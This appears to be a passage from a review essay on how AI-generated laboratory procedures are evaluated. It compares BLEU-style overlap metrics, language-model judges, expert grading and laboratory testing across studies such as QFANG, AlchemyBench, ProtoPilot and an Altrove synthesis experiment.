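GPT-5.6 Terra was also one of the nine contestants in BenchBench-Protocol. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5, another contestant, regrade 20 of the tasks with the same prompt. Six of the nine contestants' results, as percentages of the available points, were:

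| Contestant | Graded by GPT-5.6 Terra | Graded by Claude Opus 5 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.0 | 65.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.6 | 54.9 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.5 | 51.3 | 4.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 43.2 | 49.8 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29.5 | 33.8 | 4.3 |
| Average of all nine | 41.4 | 47.1 | 5.7 |

The two judges gave the same mark 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by two points. The top five contestants also stayed in the same order. However, Claude Opus 5 was clearly more lenient, since the 95% confidence interval for the average rise runs from 3.8 to 7.8 points. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore understate the differences between the judges when they describe them as not significant.

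Claude Opus 5's own answers gained the most. This may be self-preference, or its answers may have had more borderline criteria that a lenient judge would pass. Better answers tended to gain more, but Claude Opus 5's score rose by 19% of its original value, while no other contestant's rose by more than about 15%. Determining which judge was more accurate would require human grades for the same answers.

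The regrading also suggests that scores may not be comparable after researchers replace a judge. Companies update and withdraw their models, so a group that wants to compare a new system with QFANG's 78.2 may no longer have access to the same version of GPT-5. If a different judge adds 3 points to one contestant and 11 to another, the group would have to regrade all the old procedures before comparing scores. Two versions of one model might differ less than models from two companies do, but BenchBench-Protocol doesn't test this.

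### Choosing a judge by its agreement with experts

Lederbauer and colleagues chose their judge by comparing language models' scores with those of human experts. Eleven experts in materials science and chemistry graded 80 procedures that models had extracted from 36 papers. They scored the procedures from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including materials, steps, equipment and conditions. Four language models then graded extractions on the same criteria. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 if a judge gives the same scores as the experts and close to 0 if there is no consistent agreement. They left out each judge's scores for its own extractions.

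| Judge | ICC with experts | Average difference from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.17 | −0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.07 | +0.57 |

Even the best agreement is low, and it is uncertain because each judge's result is based on only 19 or 20 papers. The 95% margin of error for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is about ±0.28, so its true agreement could be close to zero. Lederbauer and colleagues treat the ranking of the judges as only indicative.

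Much of the disagreement comes from how strict each judge is. For one extraction that the researchers consider correct, the scores ranged from 2.9 to 5.0. DeepSeek took off points for omitting amounts and equipment that the original paper never gave. Another extraction named the wrong method for growing a crystal. Gemini missed the error and gave 4.9, while DeepSeek gave 2.5 and the human score was 4.5.

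Self-preference also varied between judges. Gemini gave its own extractions 4.80 on average and the other models' 3.52. The experts also rated Gemini's extractions fairly highly, which explains part of that gap, but an excess of 0.44 points remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Claude and Qwen showed almost no preference for their own work, and DeepSeek scored its own more harshly. A group that checks several judges in this way can avoid the most biased one. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models from different families also reduced self-preference, though it didn't eliminate it.

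All four judges ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 best at extraction, as the experts did, but they disagreed with the experts about the order of the other models. Extraction is also easier to judge than a new procedure, because the judge can check every detail against the paper.

Lederbauer and colleagues had 81,000 papers to process and found Claude Sonnet 4.6 too expensive as a judge, so they used DeepSeek, whose agreement with the experts was 0.17. They used its scores to select about 30,000 of the 58,000 extracted procedures as a high-quality subset. In an earlier release, the judge had given high scores to a group of extractions with one step or none, so selecting by score alone let them through. The researchers removed them by requiring procedures to have more than one step.

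## The case for expert review and laboratory testing

Lederbauer and colleagues could compare their four judges only because eleven scientists had already graded the same kind of work. Other automatic scores also depend on people to check that they measure the right thing. Supporters of expert review prefer to ask the experts directly. They consider a procedure sound if someone able to carry it out would be willing to follow it as written, however little it resembles a recorded one.

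A stricter version of this view is that a procedure should be judged only by the result of carrying it out. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, argues that a route proposed by AI has value only once experiments have shown it to be feasible and reproducible. In *AI chemist improves reaction*, OpenAI similarly argues that an idea in medicinal chemistry has to work with real molecules and instruments.

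Recorded procedures have weaknesses that make expert review and laboratory testing attractive. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft note that companies often write patent procedures to protect intellectual property, not to help others reproduce the work. Van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues (2026), who ran 240 syntheses to test a language model's judgment, add in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* that published recipes rarely report purity and almost never report failures. Comparing generated procedures with such records can't show which plausible ones fail.

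### One chemist and 500 reactions

Vaucher and colleagues showed a trained organic chemist diagrams of 500 reactions. Each came with the recorded action sequence and their transformer's prediction, in random order. The chemist judged whether each sequence was adequate, without knowing which was which:

| | Reference adequate | Reference inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction adequate | 191 | 122 | 313 |
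| Prediction inadequate | 108 | 79 | 187 |
| Total | 299 | 201 | 500 |

The chemist accepted 62.6% of the predictions and 59.8% of the references. The verdicts differed for 230 reactions, and 122 of these favoured the prediction. If both kinds of sequence were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly 40% of the time. The assessment therefore gives no reason to think that either kind was better.

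Exact match would count 297 of the 313 predictions that the chemist accepted as failures, because they differed from the reference. Only 3.6% of the predictions on the full test set were identical to their references, and the share was similar in the sample of 500, with 19 identical pairs.

Any score based on similarity is misleading for the 122 reactions where the chemist judged the prediction adequate and the reference inadequate. To score higher on them, the model would have to write something closer to the procedure the chemist rejected.

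The quality of a reference was also unrelated to the quality of the prediction for the same reaction. Excluding identical pairs, the chemist accepted 62% of the predictions whether or not the reference was adequate. This is surprising because a difficult reaction or a wrong equation should often make both inadequate, and Vaucher and colleagues did find incorrect equations behind some of the inadequate references. Perhaps most faults arose separately, from extraction errors in the references and model errors in the predictions. Inconsistent verdicts could also have hidden a link, but it is impossible to tell with only one assessor.

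The chemist rejected three of the 19 identical pairs, but with so few pairs, the true rejection rate for perfect matches could be anywhere from about 3% to 40%. These pairs also don't test the chemist's consistency, because the two copies appeared together.

The chemist often rejected a sequence because of a single incorrect action. This makes the assessment much stricter about serious errors than a score that averages over words or steps, but the results also depend heavily on what this chemist considered an error.

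Hiding the source of each sequence prevented the chemist from favouring the human version, but personal habits, such as a preference for certain work-ups, could still influence the chemist's judgement. The 500 reactions also can't cover the field well, because the patent records contained 944 classes of reaction. Vaucher and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to assess quality across different areas of chemistry.

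"Adequate" also had a limited meaning, since the sequences contained no quantities and almost no information about the atmosphere. A chemist could approve the order of the steps without knowing whether the model would choose sensible amounts. Vaucher and colleagues call the accepted predictions adequate for execution "without human intervention", which seems too strong given these gaps. The assessment did not include carrying out any of the sequences, and they advise readers to check every predicted sequence for safety before using it.

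### What expert grading costs

Careful grading takes a lot of time. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) introduced AlchemyBench, which tests whether models can plan the synthesis of a material. A model is given the target material, the method and the intended use, and must list the raw materials and equipment, write the procedure and predict the results of measuring the product.

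Eight volunteers in materials science each graded the same 20 answers from two models, GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, which took 23 minutes per answer on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.6 minutes. At that pace, the volunteers spent about 61 hours in total.

AlchemyBench's full test set has 1,641 recipes. One person would need about 630 hours, or nearly four months of full-time work, to grade a single model's answers. Having three people grade all five model versions that Kim and colleagues compared would take more than 9,400 hours. The team instead checked several candidate judges against the volunteers' grades, then used a language model for the full comparison.

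### How far experts agree

Expert grades make a good standard only if different experts would give similar ones. Kim and colleagues measured this with a form of the intraclass correlation called ICC(3,k), where k is the number of graders:

$$\text{ICC}(3,k) = \frac{B - W}{B}$$

B measures how much the answers differ in quality. It is the variance of their average scores, multiplied by k. W measures how much the graders still disagree about particular answers after an adjustment for how strict each grader is overall.

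Suppose two cooks score three recipes. One gives 1, 3 and 5, and the other gives 2, 3 and 4. The averages are 1.5, 3 and 4.5, with a variance of 2.25, so B is 4.5. W is 0.5, and the ICC is (4.5 − 0.5)/4.5, or 0.89. It would still be 0.89 if the second cook had given 1, 2 and 3, because a constant difference in strictness doesn't affect the ICC. If the second cook had given 4, 3 and 2, the averages would be almost the same, and the ICC would be −8.

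Unlike an ordinary correlation, this ICC can fall far below −1. *Reliability of DNA methylation measures using Illumina methylation BeadChip*, which uses a closely related form, interprets negative values as a sign that the true ICC is close to 0.

Kim and colleagues calculated the ICC for all eight graders and for the three from the group that reported the most confidence in its grades. These figures describe the reliability of a group's average score, which usually improves as the group grows. A standard conversion estimates the agreement between individual graders:

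$$r = \frac{\text{ICC}(3,k)}{k - (k-1)\,\text{ICC}(3,k)}$$

The last two columns of the table apply it to the published figures:

| Criterion | ICC, three confident graders | ICC, all eight | Individual agreement, three | Individual agreement, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Suitable equipment | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Complete procedure | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
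| Similar to the reference | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Feasible in a laboratory | 0.70 | −0.58 | 0.44 | −0.05 |
| Overall score | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

The experts should be best at judging feasibility, since the question was whether a laboratory could realistically carry out the procedure. The three confident graders agreed on it moderately well (ICC 0.70), but the ICC across all eight was −0.58. Converted to agreement between individual graders, that value is about zero, which suggests that the eight had no common view.

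The conversion also changes the result for materials, where individual agreement was practically the same in both groups. Kim and colleagues conclude that the larger panel reached a better consensus, but its higher figure (0.80 against 0.61) comes from averaging more people.

The experts' confidence is not a good enough reason to rely on some of them and ignore the others. Five of the eight graders were master's students, including all three of the confident ones, and two were PhD candidates. The group with the PhD candidates was the least confident, averaging 1.90 compared with 4.47 for the confident three. The confident three also came from the same institution, so they may have agreed partly because they had learned the same habits.

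Kim and colleagues also had a small sample of 20 answers to ten tasks. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* gives a common scale on which an ICC between 0.50 and 0.75 counts as moderate, but the scale is meant for at least 30 varied items and three raters.

Some disagreement among graders may be reasonable, because a procedure can suit one laboratory and not another. Liu and colleagues used QFANG to generate two procedures for the same reaction. When they asked for cheap reagents, the procedure used an inexpensive combination and a reaction time of 16 hours. When they asked for the highest purity, it used a reagent that costs more than twice as much per gram and a reaction time of 2 hours. A grader who doesn't know the user's priorities could sensibly prefer either. More specific criteria would probably remove some of the disagreement, but not the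 part caused by graders' limited experience.

### Experts and rubrics in 2026

Two systems from 2026 combine expert judgment with a rubric in different ways. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProtoPilot, which turns a plain-language request into a protocol and then into code for a laboratory robot. It writes its protocols with Thoth, the model Sun and colleagues trained. An automatic rubric with seven parts scored the protocols on 294 tasks, and human experts ranked a smaller set.

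For that smaller set, three laboratory scientists ranked protocols from seven systems for 34 requests, without knowing which system had written each one. ProtoPilot came first in 70.6% of the rankings and in the top three in 90.2%. Random ranking would give 14.3% and 42.9%.

One scientist ranked ProtoPilot first for 91.2% of the requests, another for 82.4% and the third for only 38.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to differences in strictness, but a strict judge and a lenient one who agree about quality would rank the protocols in the same order. The third scientist must have valued different things or noticed different faults. Even so, no other system came first in more than 21% of any scientist's rankings, so ProtoPilot led in all three scientists' rankings.

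Jiang and colleagues also report a Kendall's W of 0.495, which they call moderate agreement. Kendall's W measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when all of them are identical. With three judges, however, random rankings produce an average W of 0.33, not 0. Their value corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.24 between two scientists' rankings.

Scientists often disagreed about which of two protocols was better for a single request, but averaging their judgments over many requests gave a fairly clear order of systems. That order was close to the rubric's, with a rank correlation of 0.929. This supports using the rubric to compare whole systems, but it doesn't show that the rubric can identify the better of two protocols for one request.

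Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BioMARS 2.0*, gave experts a different job. BioMARS finds a published method, plans the steps and writes a protocol. The researchers compared it with FlashRAG, a toolkit for generating text from retrieved documents, on 47 tasks with four language models, which produced 376 protocols. A computer-assisted process scored each one against a checklist for its task, and experts reviewed the assessments and confirmed the final scores:

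| Part of the checklist | Points | How a protocol gains or loses them |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 30 | Gains points for each required part; loses 2 for each unrelated experiment |
| Accuracy | 30 | Loses 1, 2 or 4 for each departure from the source article |
| Logic | 20 | Loses 1, 2 or 3 for each inconsistency, such as a wrong order |
| Structure | 10 | Gains up to 2 on each of five criteria |
| Detail | 10 | Gains points for the share of relevant parameters it keeps |

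BioMARS averaged between 86.7 and 94.7, depending on the language model, while FlashRAG averaged between 73.8 and 82.0. Reviewing a proposed score is presumably much quicker than grading from scratch, which makes 376 protocols manageable. But a reviewer who sees a plausible score may be inclined to accept it. The confidence intervals don't account for this risk, since Qiu and colleagues state that the intervals reflect variation between tasks, not uncertainty about the evaluators.

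The checklist also limits how much the experts' knowledge can affect the result. Accuracy means agreement with the source article, so a protocol that repeats the article's errors would still look accurate. A single error lowers the score by at most 4 points, and each defect counts under only one heading, so a protocol with one fatal mistake could score 96. The chemist in the IBM assessment would probably have rejected such a protocol.

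### Procedures that someone carried out

Before a robot runs a procedure, software can check whether the machine is able to attempt it. *ChemCrow* (2023), which describes a system that lets a language model use chemistry tools, reports that IBM's robotic platform often rejected predicted procedures at this check for reasons such as too little solvent. The system revised them until they passed, and the platform then made four compounds as intended.

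Jiang and colleagues tested robot code more strictly, requiring each program to be valid, match the protocol's parameters and export to the robot's own software, which checks for problems such as impossible volumes or two containers in one place. ProtoPilot's code passed in 96.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5's code scored 86.1 out of 100 on a quality rubric but passed only 17.7% of the time. Instructions that score well on a rubric can therefore be unusable on a particular machine, though a program that passes the software check may still describe an experiment that fails.

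ProtoPilot's laboratory results are more informative. In a simple test, bacteria grew in all 96 wells the robot had filled, and the blank wells stayed clear. In a harder test, the researchers wanted 16 altered versions of two genes for light-producing enzymes, and sequencing confirmed 15 of them.

The hardest task, assembling four pieces of DNA and copying them in bacteria, initially failed at two points. Preparing the carrier DNA gave an unwanted by-product, which disappeared after ProtoPilot redesigned the primers, the short pieces of DNA that start DNA copying. Later, bacteria grew on a control plate that should have stayed empty. ProtoPilot attributed this to weakened antibiotic and too much liquid in the plates. The revised protocol changed both, and the next attempt succeeded.

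An expert reading the original protocol could hardly have known that the antibiotic would be too weak. A laboratory test therefore finds problems that a review misses, but it also tests the materials and the handling, so a failed experiment doesn't always mean that the procedure was wrong.

The result also depends on the definition of success. Each of the four pieces of DNA produced at least one correct copy, a success rate of 100%. Of the 48 bacterial colonies that the researchers sequenced, 29 were correct, or 60%. Similarly, a chemical procedure with a 4% yield makes the product, but few chemists would want to use it.

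Jiang and colleagues report laboratory experiments only for ProtoPilot. The experiments show that its protocols can work once users have answered questions about materials and equipment. They don't show that the protocols the scientists ranked lower would have failed.

The laboratory work on BioMARS provides even less evidence about its checklist scores. Qiu and colleagues evaluated the written protocols separately, as texts for people to review before any laboratory use. In another study, a robot grew retinal organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate the retina, while the system adjusted the conditions. The average score, which measured how closely images of the organoids resembled successful examples, rose from 0.435 in the first round to 0.923 in the third. This tested the system's choice of conditions, not the quality of the 376 protocols. Researchers also tested six drugs that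 the system had suggested, but they ran those experiments themselves.

Generated chemical procedures have also been tested in the laboratory on a larger scale. In *Collective intelligence for AI-assisted chemical synthesis*, Li, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) developed MOSAIC, which combines many specialised language models. An early version of the work, *Collective Intelligence of Specialized Language Models*, reports that more than 35 new compounds were synthesised, and the cancer review gives MOSAIC's success rate as 71%. These results are much stronger evidence that generated procedures can work than any overlap score. To judge whether 71% is good, though, a chemist would need to know how often procedures written by experienced chemists succeed at the first attempt on the same reactions.

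Laboratory testing is also a bad way to discover that a procedure is dangerous, because the test itself may cause an accident. Someone has to review the procedure first, and BioMARS requires human approval partly for this reason. A run without an accident doesn't prove that a procedure is safe either, because a dangerous procedure may cause harm only some of the time.

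## Whether the scores agree with experts and with laboratory results

The four views disagree first about the factual question of whether a score goes up when a procedure gets better. Researchers usually test this by comparing automatic scores with experts' grades, and the answer can depend on the level at which they compare them. A metric has item-level agreement if it ranks single procedures as experts do, and system-level agreement if it ranks models as experts do after researchers average each model's scores over many tasks.

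A metric can have the second kind of agreement with very little of the first. Suppose two models write recipes for the same four dishes, and a cook grades each recipe from 1 to 5:

| Dish | Model A, cook's grade | Model A, metric | Model B, cook's grade | Model B, metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 2 | 40 | 3 | 50 |
| Omelette | 4 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Curry | 2 | 50 | 3 | 60 |
| Bread | 4 | 50 | 5 | 60 |
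| Average | 3 | 45 | 4 | 55 |

The metric and the cook both rank model B first. But within each model, the correlation between their scores is exactly zero, so the metric can't help someone decide which of model B's recipes to cook.

Averaging can turn weak item-level agreement into a reliable ranking of models. Let r be the correlation between a metric and expert grades for a single model's procedures, and let d be the true gap between two models, in standard deviations of quality. If the metric's errors don't depend on which model wrote the text, the chance that it ranks the two models correctly after n procedures from each is roughly

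$$P \approx \Phi\left(r\,d\,\sqrt{n/2}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. For a fairly small gap of d = 0.3, the formula gives:

| Procedures from each model | Metric with r = 0.2 | Metric with r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58% | 78% |
| 200 | 73% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% | almost 100% |

The weaker metric needs 16 times as many procedures to do as well as the stronger one. BLEU takes so little compute that scoring the extra procedures is easy, which is probably the best argument for using it. However, averaging doesn't remove a bias against one model's style, so the formula fails if the metric's errors depend on the model. For the same reason, good agreement on individual procedures doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models.

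### Twenty recipes and eight experts

Kim and colleagues used their eight volunteers' grades for 20 AlchemyBench recipes to test item-level agreement. The recipes were two models' attempts at ten syntheses, which a senior materials scientist had chosen for variety. The researchers correlated the experts' overall scores with three automatic metrics and four model judges. They did this for the three most confident experts and for all eight:

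| Metric or judge | Three experts | All eight | Approximate 95% interval, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.16 | −0.23 | −0.61 to 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.06 | −0.12 | −0.53 to 0.34 |
| BERTScore | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.62 to 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.01 to 0.74 |
| o3-mini | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.03 to 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, August version | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.23 to 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, November version | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.46 to 0.90 |

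The intervals in the last column come from a standard formula that treats the 20 recipes as independent. But each synthesis appears twice, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

With 20 recipes, a correlation must be above about 0.44 or below about −0.44 to be unlikely to arise by chance. None of the correlations for BLEU, ROUGE-L or BERTScore is near either threshold. The negative signs are therefore not evidence that a higher BLEU score indicates a worse recipe. The data would also fit a weak positive correlation of 0.2, which could still be enough to rank models, as the formula above shows.

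The difference between the overlap metrics and the best judges is much too large to be due to chance, even with only 20 recipes. But the sample is too small to show which judge is best. The August version of GPT-4o agreed most closely with the three confident experts, while the November version agreed most closely with all eight. Kim and colleagues chose the August version for their full comparison of models. Picking the best of several judges on 20 recipes also tends to overstate the winner's agreement with experts, so its agreement on new recipes would probably be a little lower than 0.80.

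The experts' disagreements with one another put a limit on how well any judge can do. If a judge measured exactly what the experts' grades have in common, its correlation with their average would be about the square root of their intraclass correlation:

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\text{ICC}}, \qquad \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87 \text{ (three experts)}, \qquad \sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.82 \text{ (all eight)}$$

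Against those limits, 0.80 and 0.75 are very good results.

They are less impressive criterion by criterion. Kim and colleagues give these correlations for the November version of GPT-4o:

| Criterion | Three experts | All eight |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable materials | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Suitable equipment | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Complete procedure | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Procedure similar to the reference | 0.56 | 0.41 |
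| Procedure feasible in a laboratory | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Suitable measurements of the product | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Predicted properties similar to the real ones | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Feasibility is the criterion closest to whether a procedure would work, and the judge's feasibility scores did not agree with the experts' at all. This means little for the full panel, because the eight experts did not agree with one another about feasibility. The three confident experts did, but the correlation between the judge's scores and theirs was also −0.04. The judge's good overall result seems to come mostly from its scores for the choice of materials, the measurements and the resemblance to the published recipe. The overall correlation of 0.75 is therefore little reassurance to a laboratory that wants to know whether it can carry out a procedure.

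AlchemyBench is also an unusually hard test for overlap metrics. The models receive so little information about each task that many different recipes could be correct, and the experts' overall score also covers equipment and measurements. QFANG receives the whole reaction equation and writes in a fixed format, which leaves fewer ways for a good procedure to differ from its reference. BLEU might well agree better with chemists on QFANG's procedures, but confirming this would require a similar test.

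### Short answers about plants

Overlap metrics did slightly better in a study of botanical questions. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models to answer questions about plant descriptions in French. A biodiversity expert graded 100 randomly chosen answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Correlations with the expert's grades for accuracy were 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. All three metrics correlated a little better with the grades for relevance, where BERTScore reached 0.42. None correlated above 0.11 with the grades for correct use of botanical terms.

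These correlations are weak but positive. One likely reason is that the description given to the model contains the answer to each question, much as a patent contains the actions to be extracted from it.

Even so, the metrics could badly misjudge a single answer. One question asked for the colour of the hairs under a plant's leaflets, and the reference answer was that the hairs are white. The model's answer, that the underside has fairly dense, semi-erect white hairs, got full marks from the expert but a BLEU score of 1.7 out of 100. Another question asked which organs a description mentions. The model's list left out the peduncle (the flower stalk), so the expert took off a point for completeness, but its BLEU score was 50.6, about 30 times the first answer's score.

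In one case, a correct answer got a BLEU score of only 8.2 because the reference covered more than the question did. The question was about the base of the leaves, and the model answered that it is wedge-shaped, but the reference also described the tip.

Nainia and colleagues also argue that high-scoring answers can contain serious factual errors. That may be true, but their data contain few errors to test it on. The average grade for accuracy was 4.74, so the expert took off only 26 points across the 100 answers, and at most eight answers can have been graded 2 or lower. The three answers they print to illustrate the mismatch all have full marks for accuracy. The study is therefore better evidence that overlap metrics underrate good answers than that they overrate bad ones. With so few bad answers, even an excellent metric might have had only a modest correlation with accuracy. One expert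 also gave all the grades, so there is no way to tell how far a second would have agreed.

### Ranking whole models

The QFANG results look much better for the defenders of overlap. BLEU-4 and the GPT-5 judge of Liu and colleagues put four systems in the same order, and the table shows how much each score rises from one system to the next:

| From | To | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | GPT-5's score |
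|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with three examples | QFANG-8B, before reinforcement learning | 54.4 to 59.4 (+5.0) | +3.9 | +1.7 | 67.8 to 72.3 (+4.5) |
| QFANG-8B, before reinforcement learning | QFANG-32B, before reinforcement learning | 59.4 to 59.7 (+0.3) | +0.4 | +0.2 | 72.3 to 74.2 (+1.9) |
| QFANG-32B, before reinforcement learning | QFANG-8B, after reinforcement learning | 59.7 to 61.3 (+1.6) | +0.9 | +0.9 | 74.2 to 78.2 (+4.0) |

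The four systems rank in the same order by BLEU-4 as by the judge's score. Two unrelated rankings of four systems would match only about one time in 24. A group that only wanted to know which system to develop further could have used BLEU-4 without the judge.

The sizes of the gaps match less well. Reinforcement learning put the small QFANG model 1.6 BLEU points ahead of the large one, which looks like a minor gain next to its lead over GPT-5. The judge's score rose by 4.0 points, almost as much as it did between GPT-5 and the first version of QFANG. If the judge is right, BLEU-4 ranks the models correctly here but is a poor measure of how much better one is than another.

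The order also differs for a fifth system, GPT-5 with one example. It scores higher on BLEU-4 than GPT-5 with three examples, but Liu and colleagues describe the three-example version as the strongest competitor under the judge. ROUGE-L and METEOR also rank the three-example version higher. A group that relied on BLEU-4 alone would have compared QFANG with the weaker version of its main rival.

GPT-5 passed a control test that used gross errors, but chemists didn't rank these systems, so the results show only that BLEU-4 agrees with GPT-5. The two scores are also not independent, because both compare a procedure with the same patent reference and both favour QFANG for writing in the required format. Three of the four systems are versions of one model with the same training data, which probably makes their errors more alike than those of unrelated models. Averaging overlap scores works best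 when errors are alike, so the result may not hold for models from different companies.

In *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics* (2009), Reiter and Belz compared BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics with human ratings of whole systems, in this case several programs that write wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs. In one experiment, the programs all received the same facts to express, and people rated how clear and readable the forecasts were. In another, the forecasts also differed in content, and people rated that as well. Reiter and Belz concluded that the metrics may be a useful measure of language quality, though the evidence was weaker than they would have liked. They found that the metrics were not useful for measuring content quality.

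A chemist reading a generated procedure cares almost entirely about its content, because most of the systems in the QFANG comparison write fluently and the action format leaves little room for style. Wind forecasts, however, have a tiny vocabulary and very simple grammar, and Reiter and Belz warn that results from them may not carry over to other fields.

Reiter and Belz also found that the human texts weren't necessarily the best. Nine experienced forecast readers gave one program's texts an average of 3.82 out of 5 and the professional forecasters' texts 3.22, a difference that could be due to chance. They point out that a metric with human references measures how closely a text matches what writers write, but users care about how it affects readers. The same caution applies in chemistry, since IBM's chemist accepted about as many predictions as references.

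### When GPT-4 graded chemistry

Model judges can also rank systems wrongly. The best-known case in chemistry involves ChemCrow, which gives GPT-4 access to chemistry software. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) compared it with GPT-4 alone on 14 tasks, including planning syntheses, designing molecules and explaining reactions. Four chemists assessed the answers for correct chemistry, quality of reasoning and completion of the task. GPT-4 also graded them, acting as a teacher marking students' work.

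The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, giving it an average accuracy score of 9.24 out of 10, compared with 4.79 for GPT-4 alone, according to *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*. The GPT-4 judge preferred GPT-4. Bran and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4's more fluent and apparently complete answers, which contained errors that the chemists found on closer reading. The chemists preferred GPT-4 only on easier tasks, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could largely rely on what it had memorised.

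Bran and colleagues argue that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question also lacks the knowledge to grade answers to it. They concluded that such judges were unusable wherever factual accuracy matters and could not replace experts "for now". Their results supported that conclusion, but current judges have major advantages over the one they tested. GPT-4 is several generations old and had no reference answer to compare with, whereas QFANG's judge is given the patent procedure. GPT-4 may also have favored its own answers, although it did the reasoning in ChemCrow too.

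The comparison is still a useful warning about averages. If GPT-4 consistently gave fluent text higher scores, averaging over more tasks would not have removed that bias, because the two systems differed in fluency.

### Two hundred and forty syntheses

A metric's agreement with experts is only a substitute for its agreement with results, and the two can differ. Reiter and Belz describe a study in which medical staff viewed data from a neonatal intensive care unit as either charts or written summaries. The staff preferred the charts but were more likely to make correct decisions with the summaries. Reiter and Belz also knew of no study in translation or summarisation that had found a strong correlation between any automatic metric and how well people performed a task with the text.

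Van Tilborg and colleagues at Altrove, a Paris company that develops new materials, directly compared a model's judgments with laboratory results. They made eight oxides by solid-state synthesis, which means mixing powders and heating them in a furnace. They tried the same 30 heating programmes on each oxide and used X-ray diffraction to measure how much of each product was the intended compound. Seven of the 240 samples were lost, for example because they evaporated or fused to the crucible.

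GPT-5.6 Sol then compared pairs of recipes for the same material and had to pick the recipe in each pair that gave the purer product. It saw each pair in both orders and had no reference procedure. Across 2,795 pairs, excluding ties, it chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers repeated the test with some of the information hidden. When they removed the names of the target and the starting materials, so that the model didn't know what anyone was making, it was still right 68% of the time. When they removed the temperatures instead, its accuracy fell to 56%. The results for each material help to explain why:

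| Material | Correlation between temperature and purity | All information | Chemistry hidden | Temperature hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (never made before) | −0.55 | 62% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 (never made before) | +0.15 | 45% | 57% | 43% |
| 3 (never made before) | +0.46 | 71% | 68% | 71% |
| 4 (partly known) | +0.76 | 73% | 76% | 44% |
| 5 (few reports) | +0.61 | 75% | 71% | 63% |
| 6 (few reports) | +0.79 | 86% | 81% | 71% |
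| 7 (well known) | +0.49 | 66% | 69% | 50% |
| 8 (well known) | +0.85 | 85% | 81% | 57% |
| All pairs | | 72% | 68% | 56% |

Most of these materials came out purer at higher temperatures, and GPT-5.6 Sol usually chose the hotter recipe. It did best where heat helped most. Someone who knew nothing about the materials could get the same pattern by always choosing the hotter recipe, but would be wrong whenever a lower temperature gave a purer product.

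Material 1 was unusual in the set because it came out purer at lower temperatures. With the chemistry hidden, the model was right only 25% of the time, much worse than guessing. Identifying the material raised its accuracy to 62%, so the model had some information about the chemistry and could use it to partly correct its bias toward higher temperatures. On materials 3 to 8, the same information raised its average accuracy only from 74% to 76%.

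Van Tilborg and colleagues also compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a fixed rule that ranks hotter recipes first and breaks ties in favor of longer furnace time. They simulated a search in which a laboratory tries three recipes at a time, and scored each method from 0 (worst recipes first) to 1 (best recipes first). The model averaged 0.74 and the rule 0.72, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On material 1, however, the model scored 0.67 and the rule 0.22.

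The test shows that a judge can agree with laboratory results fairly often for a reason that has little to do with the particular reaction, so its accuracy on one set of procedures is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The researchers found further evidence when they tried 14 versions of the prompt on a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Overall accuracy stayed between 71% and 73%, while the share of pairs in which the model chose the hotter recipe ranged from 65% to 95%. The prompts changed how the judge decided but barely changed its accuracy. To find out what a judge relies on, researchers need cases in which the obvious rule gives the wrong answer.

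GPT-5.6 Sol may know more chemistry than this test shows. The two recipes in each pair had the same target and the same starting materials in the same amounts, so knowing the names of these materials could help only by suggesting how the target material responds to heating. The test is weak evidence of whether the model would notice a wrong base or a missing reagent, the errors that matter most in QFANG's task. The model also had to answer without giving an explanation. Some pairs were close to impossible to judge, because every difference in purity counted, however small, and the measurements have an error of 1% to 2%.

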